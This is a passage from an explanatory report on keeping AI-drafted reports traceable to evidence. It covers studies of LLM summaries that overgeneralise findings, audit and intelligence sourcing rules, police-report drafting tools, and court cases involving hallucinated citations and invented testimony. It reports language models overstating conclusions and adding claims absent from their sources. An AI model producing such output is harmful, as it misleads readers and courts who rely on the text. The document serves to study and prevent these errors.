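Many people will read only a summary of the report, or a summary of that summary. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, the study by Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee described earlier, is relevant to what summaries keep from the original. It examined 4,900 summaries written by GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o, ChatGPT-4.5, LLaMA 2 70B, LLaMA 3.3 70B, DeepSeek, and Claude 2, 3.5 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet.

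Peters and Chin-Yee counted a conclusion as generalised if it applied a result to a whole category of people or things, moved it from the past tense to the present, or turned it into a recommendation. One abstract, for example, concluded that an operation on the veins "was safe and could be performed successfully" in patients who had no other surgical option. DeepSeek's summary called it "a safe and effective treatment option".

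For six of the models, the researchers compared a plain request for a summary with one that also told the model not to introduce any inaccuracies. The table shows how many summaries of 100 medical abstracts had a generalised conclusion. Only 20 of the abstracts themselves had one.

| Model | Plain request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
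| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

Overall, asking for accuracy roughly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion (odds ratio 1.90, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). The interval is wide, so the true effect could be anywhere from slight to a tripling of the odds, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed the opposite effect. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy may cause it, much as people told not to think of a pink elephant think of one, but they did not test this. Lowering the temperature setting helped more than changing the wording. At a temperature of zero, which makes a model's output as predictable as possible, the odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower than at 0.7.

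This is good evidence that these models dropped limits on scope, but weaker evidence that they dropped hedges, because the broadened conclusions often kept words such as "may" and "suggests". The test is also strict, since changing "did not increase" to "does not increase" counts against a summary.

The backfire effect may not carry over to current models. When Singha Roy and colleagues tested smoothing, an instruction to match conclusions to the evidence clearly helped Claude Sonnet 5 and slightly helped GPT-5.6 Luna, though both still overstated many conclusions. This instruction may have avoided the backfire effect because it was more specific than a ban on inaccuracies.

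#### The Wellington staffing report

People also drop qualifiers when they repeat a claim. In November 2025 Wellington City Council in New Zealand released a NZ$435,000 report by Deloitte, based on a comparison of staff numbers per 1,000 households. RNZ covered it under the headline *Deloitte report suggests Wellington City Council has 330 more staff* (2025). The article also relayed a complaint from the Public Service Association, a union that opposed the cuts. The union said the report's fine print warned that its assumptions needed validation and that nobody should rely on them for decisions. The union is the only source here for the fine print, but if its account is right, RNZ's headline left out a warning that appeared in the same report as the figure.

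A smaller qualifier disappeared the same day. A letter from Wellington City Council quotes Deloitte as writing that "WCC staff estimate only ~20% of contracts are tracked" in the council's management system. RNZ reported that only 20% of contracts were in the system, without saying that the figure was approximate or that it was a staff estimate.

The warning didn't correct the number either. Council papers explained what was wrong with it only in August 2026. Wong (2026) reported in *Mayor* that Deloitte had counted current employees again as vacant posts, used three-year-old employment data from the Taxpayers' Union lobby group, and assumed that any role with "project" in its title was a duplicate. The papers called the assumptions behind the 330 "inherently flawed" and gave 284 as a more accurate figure, before allowing for other possible errors. Deloitte has stood by the report.

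The mayor, Andrew Little, said in a radio interview that AI had written "large chunks" of the report, but gave no details. Deloitte said it uses AI tools where appropriate and that a person must sign off on the findings. Consultants could double-count vacant posts without AI, so the case is better evidence about fine print than about language models. Some readers did heed the uncertainty. The council's chief executive, for example, promised from the start to assess everything in the report critically.

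The figure of 330 came from a calculation, so the council could find the errors and work out a better figure. Nobody can correct the pump draft's figure of 1,200 homes this way, because it has no calculation behind it.

### The case for expressed uncertainty

Expressing doubt in a report can still be useful. According to Terranova and colleagues, Yona and colleagues (2026) argue that people can trust a system with imperfect knowledge as long as it communicates its uncertainty honestly. Liu and Cohan cite several studies in which people judged a model's credibility better, or did a joint task more accurately, when the model expressed its confidence in words. Hedging the weakest claims in a draft also helps an editor see which ones to check first.

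Removing every hedge would make the pump report worse, since the operator's own "about 03:00" would become "03:00". A rule that allows only what the record establishes can also exclude a useful lead. If an engineer with twenty years' experience of these pumps strongly suspects the bearing, a manager should hear that.

The report can include the suspicion without inventing anything. The company can ask the engineer, add the reply to the record, and write that the engineer suspects a worn bearing but has not inspected the pump. If nobody suspects the bearing, the report can recommend inspecting it, which makes no claim about why the pump stopped.

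The argument from Yona and colleagues supports hedging only where the hedge is honest, and what makes a hedge honest depends on the setting. When a person asks a model a question and knows that it is answering from memory, an honest hedge reflects the model's confidence. In a report based on a record, readers will take "likely" to mean that the evidence points that way. A model can be sincerely confident in a claim, as far as that phrase makes sense for a model, and still mislead them if the record doesn't support it.

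### When a label is legitimate

A label is legitimate when it describes something that exists. A number can fairly be called an "estimate" if the reader can see who calculated it, from what inputs, and how.

Suppose the water company finds a survey from an earlier stoppage, in which 12 of 400 affected households had phoned to complain, and adds it to the record as E5. That is 3%. If the same share phoned this time, the 37 calls in E4 came from a total of

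37 / 0.03 ≈ 1,230 households

The report can then state: "We estimate that the stoppage affected about 1,200 homes, assuming that 3% of affected households called, as in an earlier stoppage (E4, E5)." This is the same figure as in the original draft, but it's now supported as an estimate. The match is a coincidence in this example and doesn't show that the draft's figure was a good guess.

The calculation also shows how rough the figure is. With only 12 callers in the survey, the true share could easily lie between 1.7% and 5.2% (a 95% confidence interval), or about 700 to 2,100 homes. The report should print that range. A reader can also object, for example, that some of the 37 calls may have come from the same household, or that fewer people phone at three in the morning than at noon, and can work out which way each objection would move the estimate.

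A hedged inference is acceptable if the facts behind it are cited. "The calls about low pressure began 16 minutes after pump 2 stopped (E1, E4), which suggests that the stop caused the loss of pressure" separates what the record contains from what the drafter inferred. A reader who knows of a burst main in the same district that night can reject the inference and keep both facts. A drafter can test a hedged sentence by striking out the hedged part and checking what remains. The pump sentence would still contain two supported facts, but nothing would remain of "likely because of a worn bearing".

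The label "illustrative" is fair for an openly invented example. A training manual can describe an imaginary case in which a pump has a worn bearing and 1,200 customers have no water, as long as it introduces the case as invented and does not name a real pump. The label should also appear on any table or chart that somebody might copy into a presentation without the surrounding text.

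## Traceability rules in auditing, intelligence and science

Auditors, intelligence analysts and clinical researchers had to trace statements to evidence long before language models wrote reports. Four sets of rules show how they do it:

- The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programmes for Congress. Its staff link every sentence of a report to evidence, according to GAO's *The Rigorous Process for Producing Fact-Based Information* (2019).
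- The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets rules for the auditors of public companies in the United States. The PCAOB's *AS 1215* covers the file of working papers behind an audit.
- The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) sets rules for American intelligence agencies. Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 206, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, covers citations. ICD 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), covers reasoning.
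- The international guideline ICH E6(R3) covers clinical trials of medicines. The current European text is the European Medicines Agency's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026).

| | What needs evidence | Pointer | Who checks | If evidence is missing | How long to keep it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAO report | Every sentence | Electronic link | An analyst from outside the team | The sentence gets a thumbs-down | GAO's account gives no period |
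| Company audit (AS 1215) | Each relevant claim in the accounts | Details that identify the items inspected | Supervisors on the team; later, possibly inspectors | The auditor must prove the work another way | 7 years |
| Intelligence product (ICD 206) | Each cited source, and each part of the analysis that depends on one | Numbered endnote | Review programmes in the agency and at ODNI | An urgent product can go out first, with sourcing to follow within 30 days | At least 1 year for sources that may vanish |
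| Clinical trial (ICH E6(R3)) | Each reported value | Participant code and source record | Monitors who take no part in the trial's clinical work at that site | The site explains or corrects the value | Local law sets the period |

Some of these texts are changing. The latest amendments to AS 1215 take effect on 15 December 2026, and a second annex to the clinical guideline follows in January 2027. A new edition of GAO's general auditing standards applies to performance audits that began on or after 15 December 2025, according to GAO's *Update Log*. ODNI's archived list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, includes both intelligence directives and a notice that the policies are under review.

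### What needs evidence

GAO's rule is easy to apply because nobody has to decide where one claim ends and the next begins. But a single sentence can contain many claims. The first pump draft put eight in one sentence, and the record fully supported only one of them. A checker who can only pass or fail the whole sentence must fail it, and the team then has to work out which claims were at fault. Short sentences avoid most of this problem.

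AS 1215 requires a company's auditor to document the procedures, evidence and conclusion for each of the "relevant financial statement assertions", which are claims implied by the accounts, such as that the stock on the balance sheet exists. Sentences would be the wrong unit to trace because the auditor's published report is short and a great deal of work lies behind it.

Under ICD 206, an analyst must cite a source whenever the text names it or a specific part of the analysis depends on it. That part can be an estimate, an alternative hypothesis or a confidence level. For example, an analyst who is highly confident because of one intercepted message must cite the message for both the fact and the confidence level.

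In a clinical trial, traceability can apply to a single blood pressure reading. The investigator, who runs the trial at a hospital, reports the reading to the sponsor, usually a drug company. The reported value should match the hospital's source record, or the investigator should explain the difference.

### What a pointer looks like

GAO's teams once marked up a paper draft and filed the evidence in binder after binder. They now make the links electronically.

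An auditor's pointer may be a list or a rule. An auditor who samples cheques can record their numbers, while one who inspects every cheque over $10,000 in October can record that rule. For a regular sample, the PCAOB gives the example of taking every 40th sales invoice from October to December, starting with number 452. If the invoices are numbered consecutively, the next two are 492 and 532. The water company could use a rule for its call list, such as "all calls logged as low pressure between 02:30 and 04:00", so that anyone with the frozen log could recount the 37 calls.

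An intelligence endnote gives the source's originator, title and date, a page number if there is one, and a unique identifier for the source. Analysts should cite the most original source that has the information in a usable form. This discourages them from citing three articles that all repeat one press release.

ODNI has two further rules that would have exposed many of the consulting firms' footnotes. The first requires the text to explain why a source is relevant if that wouldn't be clear to a reader who opens it. PwC would have had to explain how American packaging laws were relevant to batteries. The second puts sources that don't support any specific part of the analysis in a separate list of background reading. An editor who replaces one false reference with six loosely related ones would have to put them in that list, where nobody should mistake them for evidence.

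The clinical guideline sets standards for the evidence itself. Source records should be attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original, accurate and complete. E2, the operator's note about the restart, would do poorly on attributability because it names nobody. Investigators should also avoid unnecessary copying between the source record and the system that collects the data, since each copy can introduce an error.

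The sponsor has to keep the data traceable throughout the analysis. The sponsor should be able to trace every transformation of the data and link results to the programs that produced them, with a date and time. If a research agent reported a number from the wrong run, this check would be more likely to catch the error than a search for the number alone.

### Who checks

At GAO, a "referencer", an analyst who did not work on the report, opens each link and decides whether there is sufficient, credible evidence for the sentence. This test is stricter than checking only for support, because a document can support a sentence and still be a poor source. GAO also reviews its own quality control every year, and every three years a team of international auditors checks the records to see how well the staff linked and checked their sentences.

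In a company audit, the partner in charge and other supervisors must finish reviewing the file before the report is issued. They belong to the team whose work they review, but AS 1215 requires that an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit be able to understand the work, its results and the conclusions from the file. That auditor must also be able to tell who did the work, who reviewed it and when. ISA 230, the international standard on audit documentation, uses essentially the same test.

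The PCAOB's test improves on Rashkin and colleagues' definition of attribution, which relies on a "generic hearer" whose knowledge is unclear. The PCAOB's experienced auditor has a reasonable understanding of audit work and has studied the company's industry. The water company could apply the test by giving its report and E1 to E4 to an engineer from another district. If the engineer has to ask the drafter where a number came from, the file is incomplete.

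Clinical monitors can check a sample of the reported data against the source records. Sampling catches repeated faults much better than isolated ones. A random check of 10% of the values has a 10% chance of including one particular error, but about a 96% chance of including at least one of 30 errors. To reduce the risk, monitors following the guideline concentrate on the data that matter most. An incident report is more likely to have one invented cause than 30 similar mistakes, so checking everything, as GAO does, suits it better.

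Intelligence agencies must evaluate their products against ICD 203 and use the results to improve training. ODNI also runs periodic reviews across all the agencies and reports to Congress. Reviews of finished products can reveal bad habits, such as leaving assumptions unstated, but they come too late to help the first readers.

### When the evidence is missing

GAO's account does not explain what follows a thumbs-down. Presumably the team has to find better evidence, change the sentence or drop it.

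The PCAOB requires auditors to have enough evidence before releasing the report. If someone finds a gap in the file after the deadline for completing it, the auditor must show with "persuasive other evidence" that the team did the work and reached an appropriate conclusion. An oral explanation can clarify written evidence but is not enough by itself. An auditor without such evidence must follow a separate standard on deficient audits.

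The rule on oral explanations would also be useful for AI drafts. If an editor asks where the claim about the worn bearing came from, the model can produce a fluent answer about vibration and wear. That answer is only more text from the model and doesn't change E1 to E4.

ICD 206 lets analysts send out an urgent product without full sourcing if they can't add it in time, but they must reissue the product with the sourcing as soon as feasible and within 30 days. Some readers will have acted on it by then. The exception covers a delay in printing the citations and should not be treated as permission to write first and look for a source later.

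In a clinical trial, the sponsor should allow corrections to the data, but each correction needs a justification and supporting source records from around the time of the original entry. A note written months later to match the reported value would not be enough. If a failure to follow the rules could significantly affect participants or the reliability of the results, the sponsor should normally find the root cause and fix it. In serious cases, the sponsor should also notify the regulator, the ethics committee or both, as local rules require. A hospital that keeps breaking the rules may be removed from the trial.

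### What to keep, and for how long

Auditors under PCAOB rules must keep the file for at least seven years after releasing the report, a minimum that *AS 1215* takes from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The PCAOB (2024) cut the time they have to assemble the final version from 45 days after the release to 14. Bramwell explains in *New PCAOB Rules Would Push Auditors to Assemble Final Documentation More Quickly* that the shorter limit leaves less opportunity for improper changes. After that deadline, nobody may delete anything from the file, and anyone who adds a document must record their name, the date and the reason.

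The file must also contain any information the auditor has identified that contradicts the final conclusion on a significant issue, along with a record of what the team did about it. A team member who disagrees with the conclusion should document the disagreement. Suppose the operator tells the water company that the bearings sounded fine, and a fitter later finds one worn. The operator's remark should stay in the record even though the report relies on the fitter's finding.

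Auditors of American companies outside the PCAOB's rules have 60 days to assemble the audit file and must keep it for at least five years, according to Open Exam Prep's *3.3 Audit Documentation and Quality Management*.

Intelligence agencies keep each product, with its citations, as a document of record. They must also preserve a record of sources that may change or disappear, such as a web page or phone conversation, for at least one year. If a product has a stated period of validity, they keep its source information for that period or five years, whichever is shorter. According to Pangea Research, a newer standard covers how to cite social media posts and document the use of AI tools.

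The clinical guideline leaves the retention period to local law but requires that corrections not obscure the original entry. The sponsor should also not have exclusive control of the data, because it could then change them unnoticed. A company can apply the same idea by giving the frozen evidence record to someone other than the drafter.

### A claim register

A claim register is a table that lists each claim, its evidence, who checked it and the result. The rows below are constructed from the first pump draft.

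| Claim | Evidence for | Evidence against | Checked by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1. Pump 2 stopped at 02:14 | E1, alarm entry for pump 2 | None in E1–E4 | M. Rowe, 3 February | Supported; kept |
| C2. The stop cut off the supply to homes | E4, calls 1–37, for a pressure problem only | E4 has complaints of low pressure, not of dry taps | M. Rowe, 3 February | Overstated; now "37 calls about low pressure" |
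| C3. A worn bearing was the cause | None in E1–E4 | None in E1–E4 | M. Rowe, 3 February | Unsupported; deleted, and gap stated |

The failed claims stay in the register because someone could otherwise copy the claim about the bearing back in from an old draft, not knowing that a colleague had removed it. The company can also reopen C3 without starting again if the fitter's report arrives as E5.

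The column for evidence against a claim follows the PCAOB's rule on contradictory information. The checker must look for such evidence to fill it in, and a second person can test an entry such as "none in E1–E4". If a program made the first check, the register should name the program and its version.

Someone other than the drafter should compile the list of claims from the finished text. Otherwise a list with gaps can pass its own check, as the research agent's list of 41 runs did. After filling in the register, the checker should reread the report for factual sentences that have no row.

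### Evidence, assumptions and judgements

Some statements in a report need an argument as well as a citation. E1 is enough to support "Pump 2 stopped at 02:14", but not "the stop caused the loss of pressure". ICD 203 therefore requires analysts to distinguish information, which comes from the sources, from assumptions and judgements. An assumption is something the analyst supposes to frame or support an argument. A judgement is a conclusion based on the information, the analysis and the assumptions.

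In the pump report, the stop at 02:14 and the calls from 02:30 are information. To judge that the stop caused the low pressure, the drafter has to assume that nothing else, such as a burst main, was affecting the district's supply. Under ICD 203, the drafter should state that assumption, because the judgement depends on it, and explain what follows if it is wrong. The drafter should also consider plausible alternatives and state what new information would change the judgement, such as a repair crew's record of a burst main at 02:20.

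ODNI also fixes the meaning of words for likelihood. Analysts can use these terms or a second set, which includes "remote" and "probable":

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

If bearings had caused 9 of the last 30 unplanned stops, as in the earlier example, a worn bearing would be an "unlikely" cause of this one on that evidence alone. It could still be the most common single cause, which is a good reason to print the 30% as well. Confidence is separate from likelihood. It depends on things like the amount and quality of the evidence, and 30 stops aren't many. Analysts are not allowed to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse them.

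ODNI says intelligence analysts should not avoid difficult judgements to reduce the risk of being wrong. A manager may also need an incident report to go beyond what the documents establish. The company can give its view of what caused the low pressure, provided that a reader can distinguish that view from what the record shows.

In climate assessments, some findings rest on hundreds of studies, too many for a single footnote. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change asks its authors for a "traceable account" of how they weighed the evidence and the agreement between studies. The US National Climate Assessment publishes an account of the evidence base, the main uncertainties and the reasons for the stated confidence for each key message. These accounts are part of the assessment, so they remain available as long as it does. Outside experts review the drafts. A finding with thin evidence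 can stay in at low confidence, which is more permissive than GAO's rejection of poorly supported claims.

### Compliance and cost

Intelligence agencies have had trouble following their written rules. The US Department of Defense inspector general's *Evaluation of Controls over the Application of Analytic Standards* (2023) examined three military intelligence centres and Cyber Command. All four had programmes for applying ICD 203, but cut them back during the COVID-19 pandemic.

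The three centres kept reviewing finished products at a reduced level. Cyber Command, which has no formal duty to run such reviews, held none between March 2020 and March 2023. New analysts went without training in the standards, partly because courses stopped and partly because there were too few places. The Marine Corps centre tried its own course in 2022 but concluded that it lacked the resources to continue it.

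There is also no minimum number of products that a centre must review, so a centre could comply by reviewing very few. The actual numbers are blacked out in the published report. The officials responsible agreed with all three recommendations. A US law of December 2022 had already required annual training in ICD 203 at the intelligence agencies. In March 2023, the Defense Intelligence Agency's Office of the Inspector General issued a report on the same standards, *Evaluation of Analytic Tradecraft Standards, Project 2022-2005*. Its public notice mentions one recommendation but gives no findings.

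The DoD OIG examined whether the reviews and training took place, not whether they made the analysis more accurate. Its warning that untrained analysts may apply the standards inconsistently is plausible, but it does not identify any product that was flawed for that reason. A better test would compare the errors in reports written with and without an outside checker. The forensic study by Das and colleagues also lacked such a comparison.

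The time needed for checking is easier to estimate, at least roughly. At the speeds that Slobodkin and colleagues measured for answers to questions, checking 200 sentences would take about two hours against selected passages, or a little over three against whole documents. A GAO referencer would need longer because they also have to judge whether the evidence is credible. Even if that took five times as long, the work would fit into two days. That is little time for a report that cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, but a lot for a routine note about a pump. For the routine note, a company could check only the causes, numbers and accusations by hand.

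### What tracing does not check

A claim can be traced to the right item and still be false because the item is wrong. If the alarm clock runs six minutes slow, "02:14" will match E1 every time someone checks it, but the time will still be wrong. In a 2009 guide to data reliability, GAO told its auditors to decide whether data are good enough for the question at hand. The factors include how important the data are to the message, how much other evidence agrees with them, and the results of tracing them "to or from source documents".

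The two directions find different errors. Suppose the company has recordings of its calls. A checker who picks ten calls from the list in E4 and looks for the recordings may find entries for calls that never happened, while one who starts with ten recordings and looks for them in the list may find calls that somebody forgot to enter. Either error would make "37 calls" wrong, even though E4 lists exactly 37.

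Sources also go out of date. Open Exam Prep still gives 45 days as the deadline for assembling a PCAOB audit file. A drafter who cited it for that number would have a precise, working citation to a superseded rule. The error is easy to miss because the change came in stages. Firms that audit more than 100 public companies moved to 14 days for fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2024, and other firms followed a year later. A drafter can flag the age of the information in a source descriptor, the short note on a source's quality that ICD 206 requires where it bears on a judgement, but someone must first notice that the age matters.

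Selective evidence is harder to detect because every citation can be accurate, as in the earlier example of yearly bearing replacement. A referencer who follows the links from each sentence has no reason to look for a station where the policy made no difference. The PCAOB's rule on contradictory evidence helps, but it covers only information "the auditor has identified", so a team that never looked for such evidence has nothing to file. Listing the items that no claim cites would be a quick extra check, though it would miss a document that the report cites for something else.

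Most readers can't follow these trails and have to trust that an insider did the checking. ODNI removes the sourcing from products before releasing them to the public. The PCAOB's examples of people who may review an audit file include supervisors, inspectors and successor auditors, but not ordinary shareholders. Clinical source records are rightly confidential.

A client paying for a report can ask for more, such as a claim register. If Newfoundland and Labrador had required one with its C$1.6 million health plan, the province could have looked up each invented paper and seen which recommendations depended on it.

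## Rules for AI-drafted police, court, medical and government documents

Unlike a client who pays for a report, a driver named in a police report, a patient or the opposing party in a lawsuit can't ask for a claim register. They depend on rules about what the author must disclose, keep and sign.

Many of the new rules require authors to disclose that they used AI, which is different from linking a claim to evidence. Compare two constructed lines from a police report:

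- "The driver said he had drunk two beers. This report was written in part using AI."
- "The driver said he had drunk two beers (camera 2, 21:14:07)."

The notice in the first version is true even if the driver never mentioned beer, whereas the reference in the second lets his lawyer play the recording and check whether he did.

The rules are most developed for police reports and court filings. Hospitals and public buyers rely more on their own policies and contracts.

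| | Disclosure of AI use | Link from claim to evidence | What to keep | Who signs | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California police report | On each page or in the text, with the program's name | None required | The AI's first draft and an audit trail | The officer | The law states no penalty |
| US federal court filing | Depends on the court or judge | Factual claims need evidentiary support | Nothing specific to AI | The lawyer, or a party without one | Fines, struck filings, referral to the bar |
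| English court filing | No general duty for lawyers | Lawyers must check AI research against authoritative sources | Nothing specific to AI | The named lawyer | Costs orders, referral to a regulator, sometimes contempt |

### Police reports and Draft One

Axon, a maker of body-worn cameras, sells a program called Draft One that writes police reports. EFF, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, described in July 2025 how it works, using Axon's manuals and records from police departments:

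1. A variant of ChatGPT turns the camera's audio into a narrative. It doesn't use the video.
2. The draft contains bracketed blanks where the officer should add observations.
3. The officer edits the draft and signs an acknowledgement that it is consistent with their recollection.
4. The officer copies the text into the department's own system and closes the window, and the draft disappears.

The blanks are a good idea. Like "not established by the record", they show where evidence is missing, and here the officer writing the report was at the scene and may know the answer. But the officer can delete a blank in a second, and the finished report then doesn't show that anything was missing.

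Axon told Ars Technica (*Cops' favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used*) that the narrative comes strictly from the audio transcript and that the program requires human decisions at crucial points. But a model can still misinterpret a transcript. EFF gives the example of a suspect who says "yeah" to show he is listening, which a model could report as agreement. If a report mentions a threatening gesture, the officer may have seen one, or the model may have inferred it from an angry voice.

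Without the AI's first draft of a police report, nobody can tell whether the officer or the AI wrote a given claim. An Axon product manager said that the company's AI report-writing tool, Draft One, does not store that draft "by design", to avoid creating "disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. Another Axon employee compared Draft One to a word processor, since nobody expects an officer to save every version of a report. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) replied that, unlike a word-processed report, a Draft One report has two authors, the officer and the AI.

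EFF has the better argument, because a department that can't compare drafts with final reports can't measure how often officers correct the program. But the draft shows only where a claim came from, so someone still has to watch the video to find out whether the suspect made the gesture.

Some departments could not list the reports written with Draft One's help. The police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that such reports were "not searchable". The Palm Beach County sheriff's office in Florida, which requires a disclosure in each report, searched for the words "draft one" and found more than 3,000 reports from about four months. A disclosure therefore helps find the reports that need checking, although it is not evidence for the claims in them.

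#### California's SB 524

California passed SB 524 in 2025, and its current text is in the California Penal Code, as *Penal Code section 13663*. It requires the following when AI writes any part of an official police report:

- The report names each AI program and states that AI wrote it fully or in part.
- The officer signs to verify that they reviewed the report and that its facts are true and correct.
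- The agency keeps the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the report.
- For the same period, the agency keeps an audit trail that identifies who used the AI and any footage it used.

The signed statement, "true and correct", is stronger than Draft One's acknowledgement, "consistent with my recollection". The audit trail identifies the recording but not the moment in it, so a defence lawyer who doubts one sentence may have to play the whole recording. The section also doesn't require the agency to keep the footage, although other rules may.

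The section "applies to" programs that automatically draft narratives from camera recordings or an officer's dictation. Its definition of AI may also not cover an officer's use of an ordinary chatbot to turn typed notes into text that is pasted into a report.

According to the California Legislature's *SB 524* (2025), the bill's author argued that existing products already included disclosure footers, audit trails and saved footage. That list omits the requirement to save the first draft, which EFF said Draft One could not meet as designed. Late amendments narrowed the audit trail and provided that a draft does not count as the officer's statement, so the defence can't treat the program's words as the officer's first account.

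Utah also passed a law in 2025, SB 180, which requires a disclaimer and the officer's certification that they checked the report for accuracy. Prosecutors in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, refused to accept any narrative produced with AI's help, but said they hoped to rely on such reports in the near future.

### The duty to check a court filing

Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which is much older than language models, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that, after a reasonable inquiry, its legal arguments have a basis in law and its factual claims have evidentiary support. The lawyer may also label a factual claim as likely to have support after further investigation. This label is more honest than a hedge such as "likely a worn bearing", because the lawyer admits that the evidence is missing and commits to looking for it.

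Some courts have added rules in response to AI. One state now requires filers to verify that the legal authorities in their filings "exist and are accurately cited", according to the UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). That requirement might also cover citations to real cases that don't support the argument, depending on how strictly judges read "accurately".

England's High Court held in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025) that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources, such as official law reports, before relying on them. The duty also applies to lawyers who rely on someone else's research.

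A trainee barrister, acting for a man who needed temporary housing, cited five cases that do not exist. One had the real citation number of a dispute over a charity's business rates. The barrister also wrote that the law requires a council to house someone during a review of its decision, although the statute only permits this, using the word "may". Correcting all five citations would not have fixed that error.

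When the council's lawyers asked for the cases, the barrister drafted a reply that dismissed the problem as "cosmetic errors". The solicitor at the law centre approved the reply, changing only "me" and "I" to "we". The law centre did not routinely check the authorities barristers cited. A judge ordered the barrister and the law centre to pay £2,000 each and referred the matter to their regulators. The barrister denied using AI for research, though she later said she might have relied on AI summaries in search results without realising it.

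The High Court listed stronger sanctions, including striking out a case, contempt proceedings and referral to the police. A lawyer is in contempt only if they know the material is false or lack an honest belief that it is true, so carelessness is not enough. But the court said public criticism alone would rarely be a sufficient response to fake material.

#### Corrections that keep the claim

Lawyers have tried the same repairs as consulting firms. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a brief in the Delaware case *Leiske v. Kidd* that contained invented quotations. After opponents pointed them out, the lawyer filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but left the false descriptions of the cases. His firm had an AI policy, over 200 trained staff and an AI subcommittee, which he chaired. He had to pay $2,500 himself, but the firm was not sanctioned.

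In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a case in Oregon federal court, the lawyers deleted fake cases but kept the statements of law that relied on them. The court held that this corrected nothing and called it a coverup, according to Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data. The penalties and fees came to more than $110,000, the largest total for US lawyers in the main public database of such cases.

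#### How many cases there are

Damien Charlotin, a researcher who teaches in Paris, maintains that database. It covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, along with a few in which AI use was only alleged. *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) put the count at 712 in late December 2025. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) put it at 2,334 by 23 November 2026.

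The quarterly case counts for 2026 seem to be falling, from 462 to 435 and then 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools, but part of the fall may come from delays in finding cases. The 2026 counts add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from earlier years. That is 232 more than the database held at the end of 2025, so Charlotin seems to have found many of the older cases late. The counts for the latest quarters will probably grow in the same way.

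Vaquill AI's breakdown of the American entries in October shows who gets caught:

| US entries, 12 October 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| All | 1,492 |
| People representing themselves | 885 |
| Lawyers | 587 |
| Lawyers with a professional sanction recorded | 116 |
| Lawyers with a penalty or fee award recorded | 158 (median $3,000) |

A count of decisions can't show how often filings contain false citations, because nobody knows how many go unnoticed. Benjamin Sobel, Brandon Liu and Sunoo Park examined millions of filings from 2015 to 2025 and found no spike in invalid case citations. One reason they offer is that humans are bad at citation too, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Sobel, Liu & Park on Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026). If lawyers have always made many small errors, a few thousand invented cases could be too few to cause a noticeable rise. The result doesn't show that invented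 cases are harmless, because a judge can still read the real case behind a mistyped citation.

### Invented evidence and expert reports

An invented precedent is fairly easy to expose because case law is public. Haringey's lawyers searched for five cases and could not find them. Invented evidence is harder to expose because readers can check it only against the record of the particular case.

In September 2026 New Mexico's highest court fined a defence lawyer $5,000 over a murder appeal brief that contained testimony from witnesses who did not exist (Reuters, in The Jerusalem Post, *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*). The court also held him in contempt and referred him to a disciplinary board. His client, who is serving a life sentence, has a new lawyer. The lawyer had given ChatGPT a computer-generated transcript and other case materials, expecting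 "a bulletproof summary", but ChatGPT added testimony that was not in the record. Searching the transcript for each witness's name would have caught the invention.

Charlotin records other cases of this kind under "exhibits or submissions". In one, a person challenging a social security decision filed two fabricated items, and the court warned them and allowed a new filing. Another, in Maryland, involved one fabricated item and four misrepresented ones.

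Expert witnesses have a further problem because a court needs to know how they reached their opinions. *How Unchecked AI Exposes Expert Opinions To Exclusion* (Dyer, Karim and Park, 2025) collects several American examples.

| Case | How the expert used AI | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Kohls v. Ellison* | GPT-4o helped draft a declaration that cited two nonexistent articles and gave a wrong author for another | The court excluded the testimony |
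| *Concord v. Anthropic* | Claude formatted the citations and gave false details for a real article | The court struck one paragraph |
| *Khoury v. Intermountain* | ChatGPT helped draft a report with many misquotations | The case ended before the court ruled on the expert |
| *In re Weber* | Copilot cross-checked a damages calculation | The court found the calculation untrustworthy |

The expert in *Weber* could not remember what he had asked Copilot. When the court tried the program itself, the same prompt gave a different number each time. Dyer and colleagues sensibly advise experts to record their prompts and outputs, but in this case the prompt alone would not have reproduced the figure. A spreadsheet with the inputs and formulas would have been better evidence than the prompt or the output.

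England may soon require more disclosure from witnesses than from lawyers. In October 2026 the Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil courts, recommended that witnesses of fact declare that AI has not "generated or influenced" the substance of their statements. Experts could use AI but would have to give enough detail for the other side to test their evidence (Legal Futures, 2026, *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use" to court*). These are only recommendations, but one judge has already told experts to be open about their use of AI (So, 2026, *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use*).

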